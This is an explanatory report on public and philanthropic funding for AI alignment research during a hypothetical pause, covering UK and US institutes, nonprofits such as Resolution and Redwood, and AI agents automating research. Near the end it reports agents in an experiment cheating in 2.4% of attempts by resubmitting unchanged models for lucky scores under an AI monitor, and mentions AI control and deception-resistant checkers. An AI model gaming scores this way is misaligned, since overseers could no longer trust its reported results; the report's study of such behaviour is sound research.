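| Financial year (April to March) | AISI | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £184 million |
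| 2026/27 | £60 million | £220 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £300 million |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £300 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £400 million |

AISI's budget falls by 9% in 2026/27 and then stays flat, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. DSIT says the money is enough to "maintain current operations".

A year later, the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no yearly breakdown. If AISI spends the money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will be £100 million a year. That is about $134 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or 4% to 19% of the estimated cost of replacing Anthropic's safety research.

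*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that the increase was part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. AISI received about a sixth of the package. Another £165 million went to biosecurity, including a new laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

### How much of this is alignment research?

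The government does not publish separate budgets for AISI's testing and its alignment research. The Treasury says the extra £120 million will pay for testing, research and technical standards. If alignment research took between a quarter and half of a £100 million budget, it would receive $34 million to $67 million a year.

AISI would have fewer new models to test during a pause, so its testers could help with alignment research, but the government might need them more to check that companies obeyed the pause. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should verify how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham also read from a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. None of the four principles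 he proposed in response commits money to alignment research.

The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its publication *The Alignment Project*. For comparison, the estimate of the cost of replacing Anthropic's safety spending assumes 200 to 600 safety staff.

AISI cannot match the highest pay at labs. Even if it spent nothing on compute, grants or other staff, its regular £60 million budget would provide at most £600,000, or about $800,000, for each technical employee. The high case for Anthropic assumes $1.5 million per person. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has left for Resolution, an alignment nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving.

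Compute is a bigger problem. Anthropic's safety researchers use an estimated $0.6 billion to $2.4 billion of it a year. If AISI spent its entire regular budget on compute, that would cover 13% of the lower estimate. The government plans to expand its AI Research Resource, which provides public computing power for researchers, to 20 times its previous capacity, but AISI would have to share it with many other users.

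AISI says it has priority access to leading models, an advantage over most funders. Keeping that access during a pause would depend on the labs or on new laws.

### What the Alignment Project funds

The Alignment Project began on July 30, 2025, with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered universities and nonprofits grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with cloud computing and advice from AISI's researchers. Companies could receive investment in exchange for shares.

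In February 2026, AISI announced the first 60 awards and said that the total funding available had grown to £27 million. It had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. According to the project's current website, AISI and its partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each.

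The awards cover a wide range of research:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one AI component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. Bengio is also on the Alignment Project's advisory board.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are using the theory of rules and incentives to study how people could control advanced AI systems.
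- Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict, which might make it easier to steer models toward safe behavior.

These projects could produce ideas that labs would have missed, but few are close substitutes for a lab's safety team. An average grant might pay a few researchers for a year or two.

The fund was a significant addition to alignment funding when it started. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy had funded only about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That calculation used a narrower definition than Coefficient's own figure of $46 million. Philanthropic funding then grew much faster than the fund. Coefficient's $157 million for technical safety research in 2025 was more than four times the entire £27 million fund.

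AISI could probably have spent more. Funding the 41 shortlisted applicants who missed out would have cost about £18 million at the average grant size. Some of their proposals may not have been good enough, and even £18 million is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars a year that a pause might require. To spend that much, the Alignment Project would have to attract larger projects or new teams from the labs.

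AISI also runs smaller grant programs with other aims. Its £5 million Challenge Fund, described in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, awards up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems.

### How much of the money is public?

Only a few of the Alignment Project's backers have disclosed what they gave.

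| Backer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Canadian government | 1 million Canadian dollars, about £0.5 million |
| AISI, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA, Australian government | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | Undisclosed |
| Schmidt Sciences and other foundations and investors | Undisclosed |

OpenAI announced its share, a $7.5 million grant, in *Advancing independent research AI alignment*. BetaKit reported the Canadian contribution, which goes through the research organization CIFAR, in *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. According to CIFAR (2026), the projects it selected get 165,000 Canadian dollars for one year, with a possible second year.

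Governments supplied at most 79% of the £27 million, since OpenAI's contribution is private. If the total includes all of AWS's credits, about £16 million has no published source, and the governments' maximum share falls to 61%. Their true share must be lower, because other companies and foundations also contributed. If governments gave two-thirds of that £16 million, they supplied about 40% of the whole fund.

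AI companies supplied at least 21% of the funding, or 39% counting all the AWS credits, plus whatever Anthropic and Microsoft gave. A pause would put similar contributions to a future round at risk. AWS might still contribute, because giving away time on idle chips costs a cloud company little.

Even if the labs kept contributing to the Alignment Project, only the money from governments and foundations would replace lab spending. A lab that cut $100 million from its own safety team and gave the project $7.5 million would still be spending $92.5 million less on safety.

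### How quickly did the money arrive?

AISI's predecessor had to recruit almost from scratch. It had a small research team by September 2023, about five months after the government announced it. AISI published its first detailed test results in May 2024, 13 months after that announcement.

The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from launch to its first public awards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had planned to decide between November 5 and 19, 2025, according to its *Alignment Project Application Guidance*. It announced the awards three months later, on February 20, 2026, though it may have told some applicants earlier. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days, much faster than even AISI's original timetable.

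AISI had reason to be slower than that, because it invited applications from anyone, including people new to alignment, and assigned its own researchers to help shortlisted applicants improve their plans. In a pause, it could move faster by funding established teams that had just left a lab.

The fund recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months. Projects that started when AISI announced the awards would therefore finish between August 2026 and February 2028, at least a year after the program's launch.

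The AI Security Institute recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025), probably because government budgets run to the end of March, which would have left about four months after a decision in November. Applicants could ask to start in the next financial year instead. Four months is too short for much alignment research, and hardly anyone would leave a permanent job for such a short project.

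AISI also pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report progress. In exceptional cases it makes one payment in advance. A university can easily pay salaries while it waits, but a nonprofit newly founded by former lab staff probably cannot, and it would never build up a cash reserve. Researchers without an employer can apply, but they usually need an established organization to receive the grant for them.

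The program has not been a steady source of money either. AISI said in February that a second round would open in summer 2026. It now says on its website that it is unlikely to run a similar program this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers whose first grants end soon cannot count on renewing them.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI may be Britain's largest single program for technical AI safety. Transformer puts it at £59 million ($79 million), which is more than twice the Alignment Project's fund.

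Safeguarded AI aims to provide mathematical guarantees that an AI system is safe. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions. Choosing those assumptions is hard because researchers have to describe the relevant part of the world, and what would count as harm, precisely enough to prove anything about them. If the description leaves out something important, the system can still be dangerous even though the proof is correct.

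This approach would complement, but not replace, most of the research that labs might drop in a pause. A proof that an AI-designed control system keeps a power grid stable does little to show whether a chatbot is deceiving its users.

ARIA could fund other kinds of alignment research. Its yearly budget will grow by £216 million between 2025/26 and 2029/30. That increase is more than three times AISI's regular budget, and DSIT says it will look to increase ARIA's budget further if new investment opportunities arise. But ARIA funds many fields, so alignment research would have to compete with its other programs for the money.

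### Finding more money in an emergency

The British government could start its response to a pause by redirecting money it has already allocated. DSIT plans to spend £58.5 billion on research and development between April 2026 and March 2030. AISI's regular budget is 0.4% of that. Moving 2% of the total to alignment research would provide about £290 million ($390 million) a year, which would cover the low estimate of $350 million for the Anthropic safety research that would still be worth doing in a pause.

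DSIT has given itself some freedom to do this. It says it will move money from programs that underspend or perform badly to promising ones. It can also carry some money into the next financial year when a project is late, which would help with grants that are slow to start. But most of its budget goes to universities, research councils and European programs that have plans for the money, so large transfers would meet strong resistance.

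The Treasury can also add money during the year from a reserve for urgent costs that departments could not have foreseen. Parliament votes on the increase later, usually near the end of the financial year. In 2025/26, DSIT received £156 million this way for the satellite company Eutelsat, according to its memorandum to Parliament. That was more than twice AISI's budget for the year. If labs' safety spending suddenly collapsed, DSIT could plausibly claim money from the same reserve, but only for a year or so, after which ministers would have to find a permanent budget.

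Subsidy law makes it harder to pay the labs themselves. Under the Alignment Project's rules, a business may be ineligible for a grant if it has already received more than £315,000 in certain small public subsidies over three financial years. Larger subsidies are legal but have to pass further tests. The government could more easily fund former lab researchers at a university or nonprofit, but the researchers might lose access to the models and chips they used at the lab.

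## United States federal money for AI safety research

Most of the leading AI labs are American, so few pauses would work without the US government. Its center for testing AI models is small, and its much larger science agencies spend very little on alignment research.

### What CAISI costs

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for the government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that researches measurement and helps industry write technical standards. The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News'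 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The budget documents still use CAISI.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Money for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Approved by Congress |
| 2025 | $10 million | Approved by Congress |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Approved by Congress |
| 2027 | $27 million | Requested by the White House |

The first three figures come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and the request comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the request at $28 million. The submission lists $11 million in existing funding and $16 million in new money, so $27 million is probably right.

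CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. The loan covers fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. News reports disagree about how much larger the budget of Britain's institute is because only some count the loan. ABC News leaves it out and reports that Britain's institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes it and puts the figure at almost six times.

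Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. NIST had 93 positions for all its AI work in fiscal year 2026, so CAISI must have fewer. The 2027 request would add 34.

Very little of the extra $16 million would reach researchers outside the government. NIST would spend about $5.1 million on pay and benefits, $3 million on research contracts, $0.8 million on grants, and most of the rest on equipment, computing and other services. New AI scientists would earn between $144,000 and $169,000, far less than AI labs pay. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that CAISI needed more resources to recruit experts for "tours of duty".

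NIST expects the increase to raise the number of test reports that CAISI publishes in 2027 from four to eight. But in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

CAISI is very exposed to politics. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money.

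### How much of the money pays for alignment research?

Almost none of CAISI's money funds alignment research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate, which is to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities, and help industry develop voluntary standards. The center is also meant to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It could do alignment research if ministers or Congress asked for it, since its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

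The rest of NIST's AI program received about $46 million in fiscal year 2026. It mainly funds methods for measuring the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. Labs and regulators need such measurements, but this work is not alignment research.

In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million program to which Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures contributed. The program covered some alignment problems, such as detecting hidden behavior in a trained model, as well as more conventional work on making systems reliable.

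The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, focuses its AI safety work mostly on reliability and security. Its AI Quantified program looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and its SABER program attacks battlefield AI systems to find their weaknesses. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA program on interpretability, robustness and AI control, which means preventing harm from systems that may not be trustworthy. A lab might drop this kind of research in a pause. But the plan is not binding, and IFP estimates that CAISI would be too small to take part even with $26 million a year.

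The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency has helped Anthropic test whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The department's greatest asset for alignment research may be its supercomputers. If the department gave alignment projects priority over other users, these machines could supply some of the compute that labs now provide.

These programs are very small compared with the labs' spending. If CAISI's $10 million and all $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems went to alignment research in a single year, they would cover 4% of the low estimate of the cost of replacing Anthropic's safety research. Counting DARPA's work would raise the percentage, but most of that work has other aims.

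The federal government could in principle move plenty of money to alignment. NSF received $8.75 billion in fiscal year 2026, and 5% of that, about $440 million, would exceed the low estimate of $350 million a year for the Anthropic research still worth doing in a pause. But NSF may have less to move in 2027. The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 55%, to $3.96 billion, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House committee proposed $7 billion, and the Senate's bill would provide about $8.83 billion.

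In July the administration pledged $5 billion for using AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That money is meant to speed up science, not to make AI safer.

### How new money reaches a researcher

A new federal program normally goes through six steps:

1. **Request.** The agency proposes a budget, and its department and the White House revise it. In June 2026 NIST was already preparing its request for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, about 15 months later.
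2. **Authorization.** Congress passes a law that creates the program and usually sets the most it may receive. This can take years, but Congress sometimes skips it. CAISI has received money for three years without a law of its own.
3. **Appropriation.** Congress provides the money, one year at a time. The law is due by October 1 and is often months late.
4. **Spending plan.** NIST's plan needs approval from the Commerce Department, the White House budget office and then Congress before the agency gets its money, according to Szakal (2025), in *NIST Budget Update*.
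5. **Call and review.** The agency invites proposals and asks outside experts to assess them. NSF typically gives applicants about three months to write a proposal and takes about six months to decide.
6. **Award.** Grant officers check the budget and issue the grant, which takes NSF about another month.

If the appropriation is three months late and the spending plan takes two months, researchers receive their grants 15 months after the fiscal year begins. The whole process, including preparing the request, takes about two and a half years. An agency that already has the money can start at the fifth step and finish in about ten months. NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023 and its first awards that autumn.

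Congress again did not finish its spending bills before fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, so agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Such laws usually hold spending near the previous year's level and prevent agencies from starting new programs, so CAISI cannot count on its $27 million yet.

Agencies do not always spend what they receive. Congress gave NIST's AI program $51 million for fiscal year 2025, but NIST committed only $38 million of it that year. It planned to catch up in 2026 by committing $70 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. Stand Up for Science Foundation reports growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying research money, redirecting it or failing to spend it. The Senate's bill would require NSF to issue its calls for proposals on time.

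### Faster routes

In an emergency, Congress can provide money outside the yearly cycle. On February 24, 2020, the White House asked for $2.5 billion to fight COVID-19. Congress provided $8.3 billion, and the president signed the law 11 days after the request. The administration is now seeking extra money for air traffic control. It requested $30.1 billion on November 12, 2026, and raised the request to $50.1 billion within five days, after a fault grounded flights nationwide. If Congress were frightened enough, it could also fund a replacement for all three leading labs' safety research, since even the high estimate of $6.6 billion a year is small compared with the air traffic request.

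The quickest option that doesn't require Congress is to move money within an agency. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70% of its main research account, which IFP puts at about $1.1 billion. That probably overstates what they could move, because Gates and Szakal show that Congress had reserved $405 million of the account for projects it chose. If 70% of the laboratories' $844 million is flexible, moving a tenth of that 70% would raise $59 million, about six times CAISI's appropriation. But the same money pays more than 2,000 NIST staff, and other laboratories would have to cut their work.

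The Commerce Department also has a fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-time expenses. Other agencies can buy tests from CAISI or lend it staff. IFP thinks these purchases and staff loans would not be enough to run even a minimal version of CAISI.

Once the money is available, some agencies can skip much of the usual paperwork. DARPA and the Department of Energy can sign agreements called "other transactions", which are exempt from most federal contracting rules. DARPA has used them for AI projects of up to $1 million, aiming to start work within three months of announcing a topic. NSF can make grants for urgent research without outside review, but has capped them at $200,000. These routes would suit a team that had just left a lab, though a large team would need many of these grants or a much bigger agreement.

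A laboratory run by a contractor could also hire faster and pay more than a government office. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor one. Creating it would take time, so it would be more useful later in a long pause than in the first months.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give safety work more money or a firmer legal basis.

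| Bill | What it would provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Up to $20 million a year for CAISI, 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million for CAISI | Draft, not yet introduced in July 2026 |
| National AI Research Resource bill | Shared compute and data for researchers | House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026 |
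| EPIC Act | A foundation that could accept private gifts to support NIST | Reintroduced, not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A testing program at the Department of Energy | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the two committee votes, and Transformer the Great American AI Act.

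The AI Security and Innovation Act only authorizes spending, so CAISI would receive nothing from it until Congress also appropriated the money. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, calls the bill's $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule currently prevents the bill from authorizing more than $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the increase. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

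At $100 million a year, CAISI would have 3% to 14% of what it would cost to replace Anthropic's safety research. Most of the money would still go to testing. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do the tasks the administration has already given it. That estimate includes only about $6 million for compute, or 1% of the low estimate for Anthropic's safety compute. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on its institute as a share of total government spending. That would be enough to replace Anthropic's safety research at the low estimate of its cost, if Congress allowed CAISI to spend the money that way.

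The EPIC Act might be more useful to philanthropists than to taxpayers. A foundation attached to NIST could use donations to fund fellowships and joint projects with CAISI, which would let donors support government-backed research. But AI companies could also donate, and CAISI would then be testing products from companies that help fund its work.

### Do the governments that would back a pause spend the money?

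Other governments' safety institutes are mostly small too, and their budgets are hard to compare.

| Government | Body | Budget | Year and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years | 2024, federal government |
| European Union | AI Office | €9 million for outside technical help on AI safety, not the office's full budget | 2025, European Commission tender |
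| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, now also the AI Safety Institute | 50 million Singapore dollars | 2022, Singapore's government |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, opened in 2024 | Unclear | – |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, opened in 2024 | Unclear | – |
| China | AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions launched in 2025 | Unclear | – |

The three known sums add up to roughly $80 million, about as much as Britain's institute receives from its regular budget in one year. They also pay for different things, since the EU's AI Office enforces a law and Singapore's center began with research on trust in digital technology generally.

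A halt under Plan S depends above all on the United States and China, but neither is known to be the largest public funder of AI safety research. The United States gives CAISI an eighth of what Britain gives its institute, and China's public spending is unclear. Britain has built the largest of these institutes, but most of the frontier models it tests come from American companies that Britain could not stop on its own.

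Current budgets are a poor guide to what Washington would spend during a pause, though. In September 2026 Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. An administration that later negotiated a worldwide halt would see the danger very differently, and would probably want to spend far more on reducing it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that interest in expanding CAISI might come suddenly, after an accident or a frightening advance. Congress could then approve billions of dollars within weeks, but a new program using NSF's normal procedures would need most of a year to award its first grants. Agencies could shorten that delay by choosing research teams and negotiating access to models and compute before a pause began.

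## Resolution, a nonprofit funded to do alignment research on a large scale

Resolution is a nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, California, that researches AI alignment. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent and announced a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving the following month. That is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI started as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). It is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made, which makes it a good test of how much research a philanthropist can buy outside the AI companies.

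Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), leads Resolution's research. His co-founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit. All seven founders came from AISI or Timaeus, so at first the grant mostly combined two existing teams and gave them more money. Britain's government also lost some of the people who had run its Alignment Project.

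### What does Resolution plan to study?

Labs mostly align a model by training it, testing it and correcting the bad behavior they find. Resolution argues that this gives little reason to expect good behavior in situations nobody can test safely, such as long projects in the real world. Before anyone uses a training method on a superhuman system, Resolution wants to know why the method works and when it will fail.

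One way to find out is to better understand how neural networks learn. Another is to prove that, with enough training and data, a method reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level, which Resolution calls an asymptotic guarantee. Resolution would prove this under simplifying assumptions, because it does not expect to prove it for real neural networks, and then try to make actual training resemble those assumptions as closely as possible.

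Irving has long worked on one candidate method, debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that telling the truth is the best strategy, even when the debaters know far more than the judge. But a proof of this would be useless if training never led the models to that strategy. Murfet's field, singular learning theory, studies how a network changes during training, and could help show which strategies a model will learn. Resolution wants both kinds of researcher in one organization because separate groups that exchange ideas every six months might do so only a few times before superintelligence arrives.

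The other areas on its list include game theory, the study of consistent "personas" in models, and ways of estimating the probability of very rare behavior. A handful of research directors will hire and run their own teams. Resolution says all of this research could fail, and it would publish any evidence that alignment is harder than people think. During a pause, such evidence would help governments decide whether it was safe to resume.

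### What $160 million can buy

Of the $160 million grant, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A small part of the $108 million will go to alignment researchers elsewhere and to services that the whole field shares. The announcement does not specify how many years the money should last or how Resolution will divide it between people and compute.

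Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. The rough estimate in the table is based on 60 people at $500,000 each, the low figure used earlier to estimate the cost of replacing Anthropic's safety research, and on Resolution spending the full $160 million.

| If the grant lasts | Total per year | Staff | Left for compute and other costs | Share of Anthropic's estimated replacement cost |
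|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $80 million | $30 million | $50 million | 2–11% |
| 3 years | $53 million | $30 million | $23 million | 2–8% |
| 4 years | $40 million | $30 million | $10 million | 1–6% |

Replacing Anthropic's safety research over three years would take between 13 and 62 grants of this size. Without the conditional $52 million, Resolution would have only $36 million a year, which would leave almost nothing for compute after paying 60 people. It will probably have fewer staff in its first year or two, which would free some money for compute.

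On these assumptions, Resolution would spend more on people than on compute unless it used up the grant within about two years. Anthropic is estimated to spend more on compute than on people. The two differ partly because Resolution plans no large training runs. It needs chips for small and medium experiments, and it pays for tokens, the units in which companies bill for use of their models, so that AI can help with the reasoning. Its salaries are well above those at universities and most nonprofits, but it won't match the equity that labs offer.

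The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, compared with nearly seven months for the Alignment Project's first awards. But Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far, so a fall in AI share prices that hurt Good Ventures could also make Resolution's grant harder to renew. Resolution hopes to raise money from a wider group of donors once it has results. At launch, it set a first target of $100 million to $150 million and said it would prepare to raise at least ten times as much if its automated research went well. That would be at least $1 billion, more than the low estimate for replacing Anthropic's safety research for a year.

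### Redwood Research and LawZero

Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, works on problems much closer to a lab's daily concerns. It helped develop AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to prevent harm from untrustworthy models. Stan reported in September 2026 that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient plans to give Redwood at least $70 million over two years, so this grant may cover one of them.

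LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, launched in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Bengio wants to build a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Such a system could check the actions an AI agent proposes and block those likely to cause harm. Resolution lists this approach among the methods it may study.

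$30 million cannot pay for all of LawZero's plan. Bengio said at the launch that he would first demonstrate the method on openly available models, then seek funding from donors, governments or labs for a version as large as the frontier models, because the checker has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Under Plan S, that training run would be illegal without a special exemption, even if a donor paid for it.

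If Resolution's grant lasts three years and LawZero spends its first $30 million over two years, the three organizations together spend about $100 million a year. That is 3% to 15% of the estimate for Anthropic alone.

### Can the field spend billions?

People in AI safety disagree about how much more money the field could use well. The blog The Counterfactual argues that research cannot use billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It recommends quickly spending several billion dollars on mass media, political campaigns and lobbying, which have experience spending such sums, while building up the safety field so that it can use the rest.

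Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers who could join founding teams is one of the main obstacles to spending money on alignment, and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring. Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

Grantmakers are scarce too. Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to direct $30 million in the first year and thought more than $100 million plausible (lukeprog). Replacing Anthropic's safety research would take 23 to 110 grantmakers at $30 million each, or 7 to 33 at $100 million each. The 30 to 60 people who do this work worldwide already have other grants to make.

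Larger grants would ease this shortage, since one person can assess a $160 million proposal in weeks but could not assess 160 proposals for $1 million each in that time. Coefficient has been moving in this direction. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026, and a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Counterfactual quotes Hazell as writing that his team had tripled its staff and its grants within a year while its impact per dollar stayed about the same. If that is right, Coefficient had not yet run short of good projects.

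Other organizations have also taken on large sums:

- Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, raised $50 million for two years. It doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six.
- The research group FAR AI secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

These grants are good evidence that donors will make larger grants, but weaker evidence that the money will produce good research, because most of the organizations have only started to expand. Resolution's conditional $52 million depends partly on hiring, so whether it receives the money will help show whether it can expand.

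A pause could supply many of the missing people. If Anthropic laid off all its safety staff, assumed earlier to number between 200 and 600, they could fill three to ten organizations of 60 people. The labs' capabilities researchers would be a much larger group. Many are excellent at training models but have never worked on alignment, so they would need direction from the few experienced people everyone else wants to hire.

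Donors can recruit from labs without waiting for layoffs. The Counterfactual, despite its doubts about research, suggests offering senior lab researchers packages of $500,000 to $1 million a year. If a thousand accepted, their pay alone would cost $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. Coefficient Giving is already looking for founders of ambitious safety projects through *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026. It thinks many lab employees could achieve more by starting their own projects.

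The pessimists seem right about the first year or so of a pause, except where a whole team leaves a lab together. Over several years, money and staff freed by the pause could expand the field greatly. How much further it could grow depends on whether AI systems can do the research themselves.

### Can AI agents do the research?

The most encouraging evidence comes from an August 2026 experiment in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

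For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to an AI monitor, which checked for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and build on the best methods.

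The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With two tests, closing 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives a score of √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions did not count.

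The agents made progress on all ten problems. The leading methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help them.

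The comparison was unfair to the researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers proposed an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Researchers at the leading labs might also have had better ideas.

Even so, an agent costs only about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost less than $1,000 per problem, not counting the chips they used to train models. At that price, a funder could afford a lot of this work.

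Most of it could also continue under Plan S. One of these chips can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in half an hour, roughly 1/5,000 of the level at which the draft treaty would require inspectors' approval. But the treaty's ban on research into better training methods might cover some of the work. Governments might also restrict access to the models that run the agents, since a model that is good at alignment research is probably good at capabilities research too.

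The larger limitation is that all ten problems come with tests that produce a score, which much of alignment research lacks. For example, nobody can yet score whether a method for supervising a superhuman system would work, because no such system exists. The agents also tended to repeat one approach. For reducing sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. In 2.4% of attempts they cheated, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

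When there is no score, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this. Experienced safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The benchmark kept 92 pairs about which they felt strongly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced humans.

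Random guessing would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error around the model's 60% is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done hardly better than chance. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used very little computation and could not search the web. Both the judges and the model might do better with more time. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

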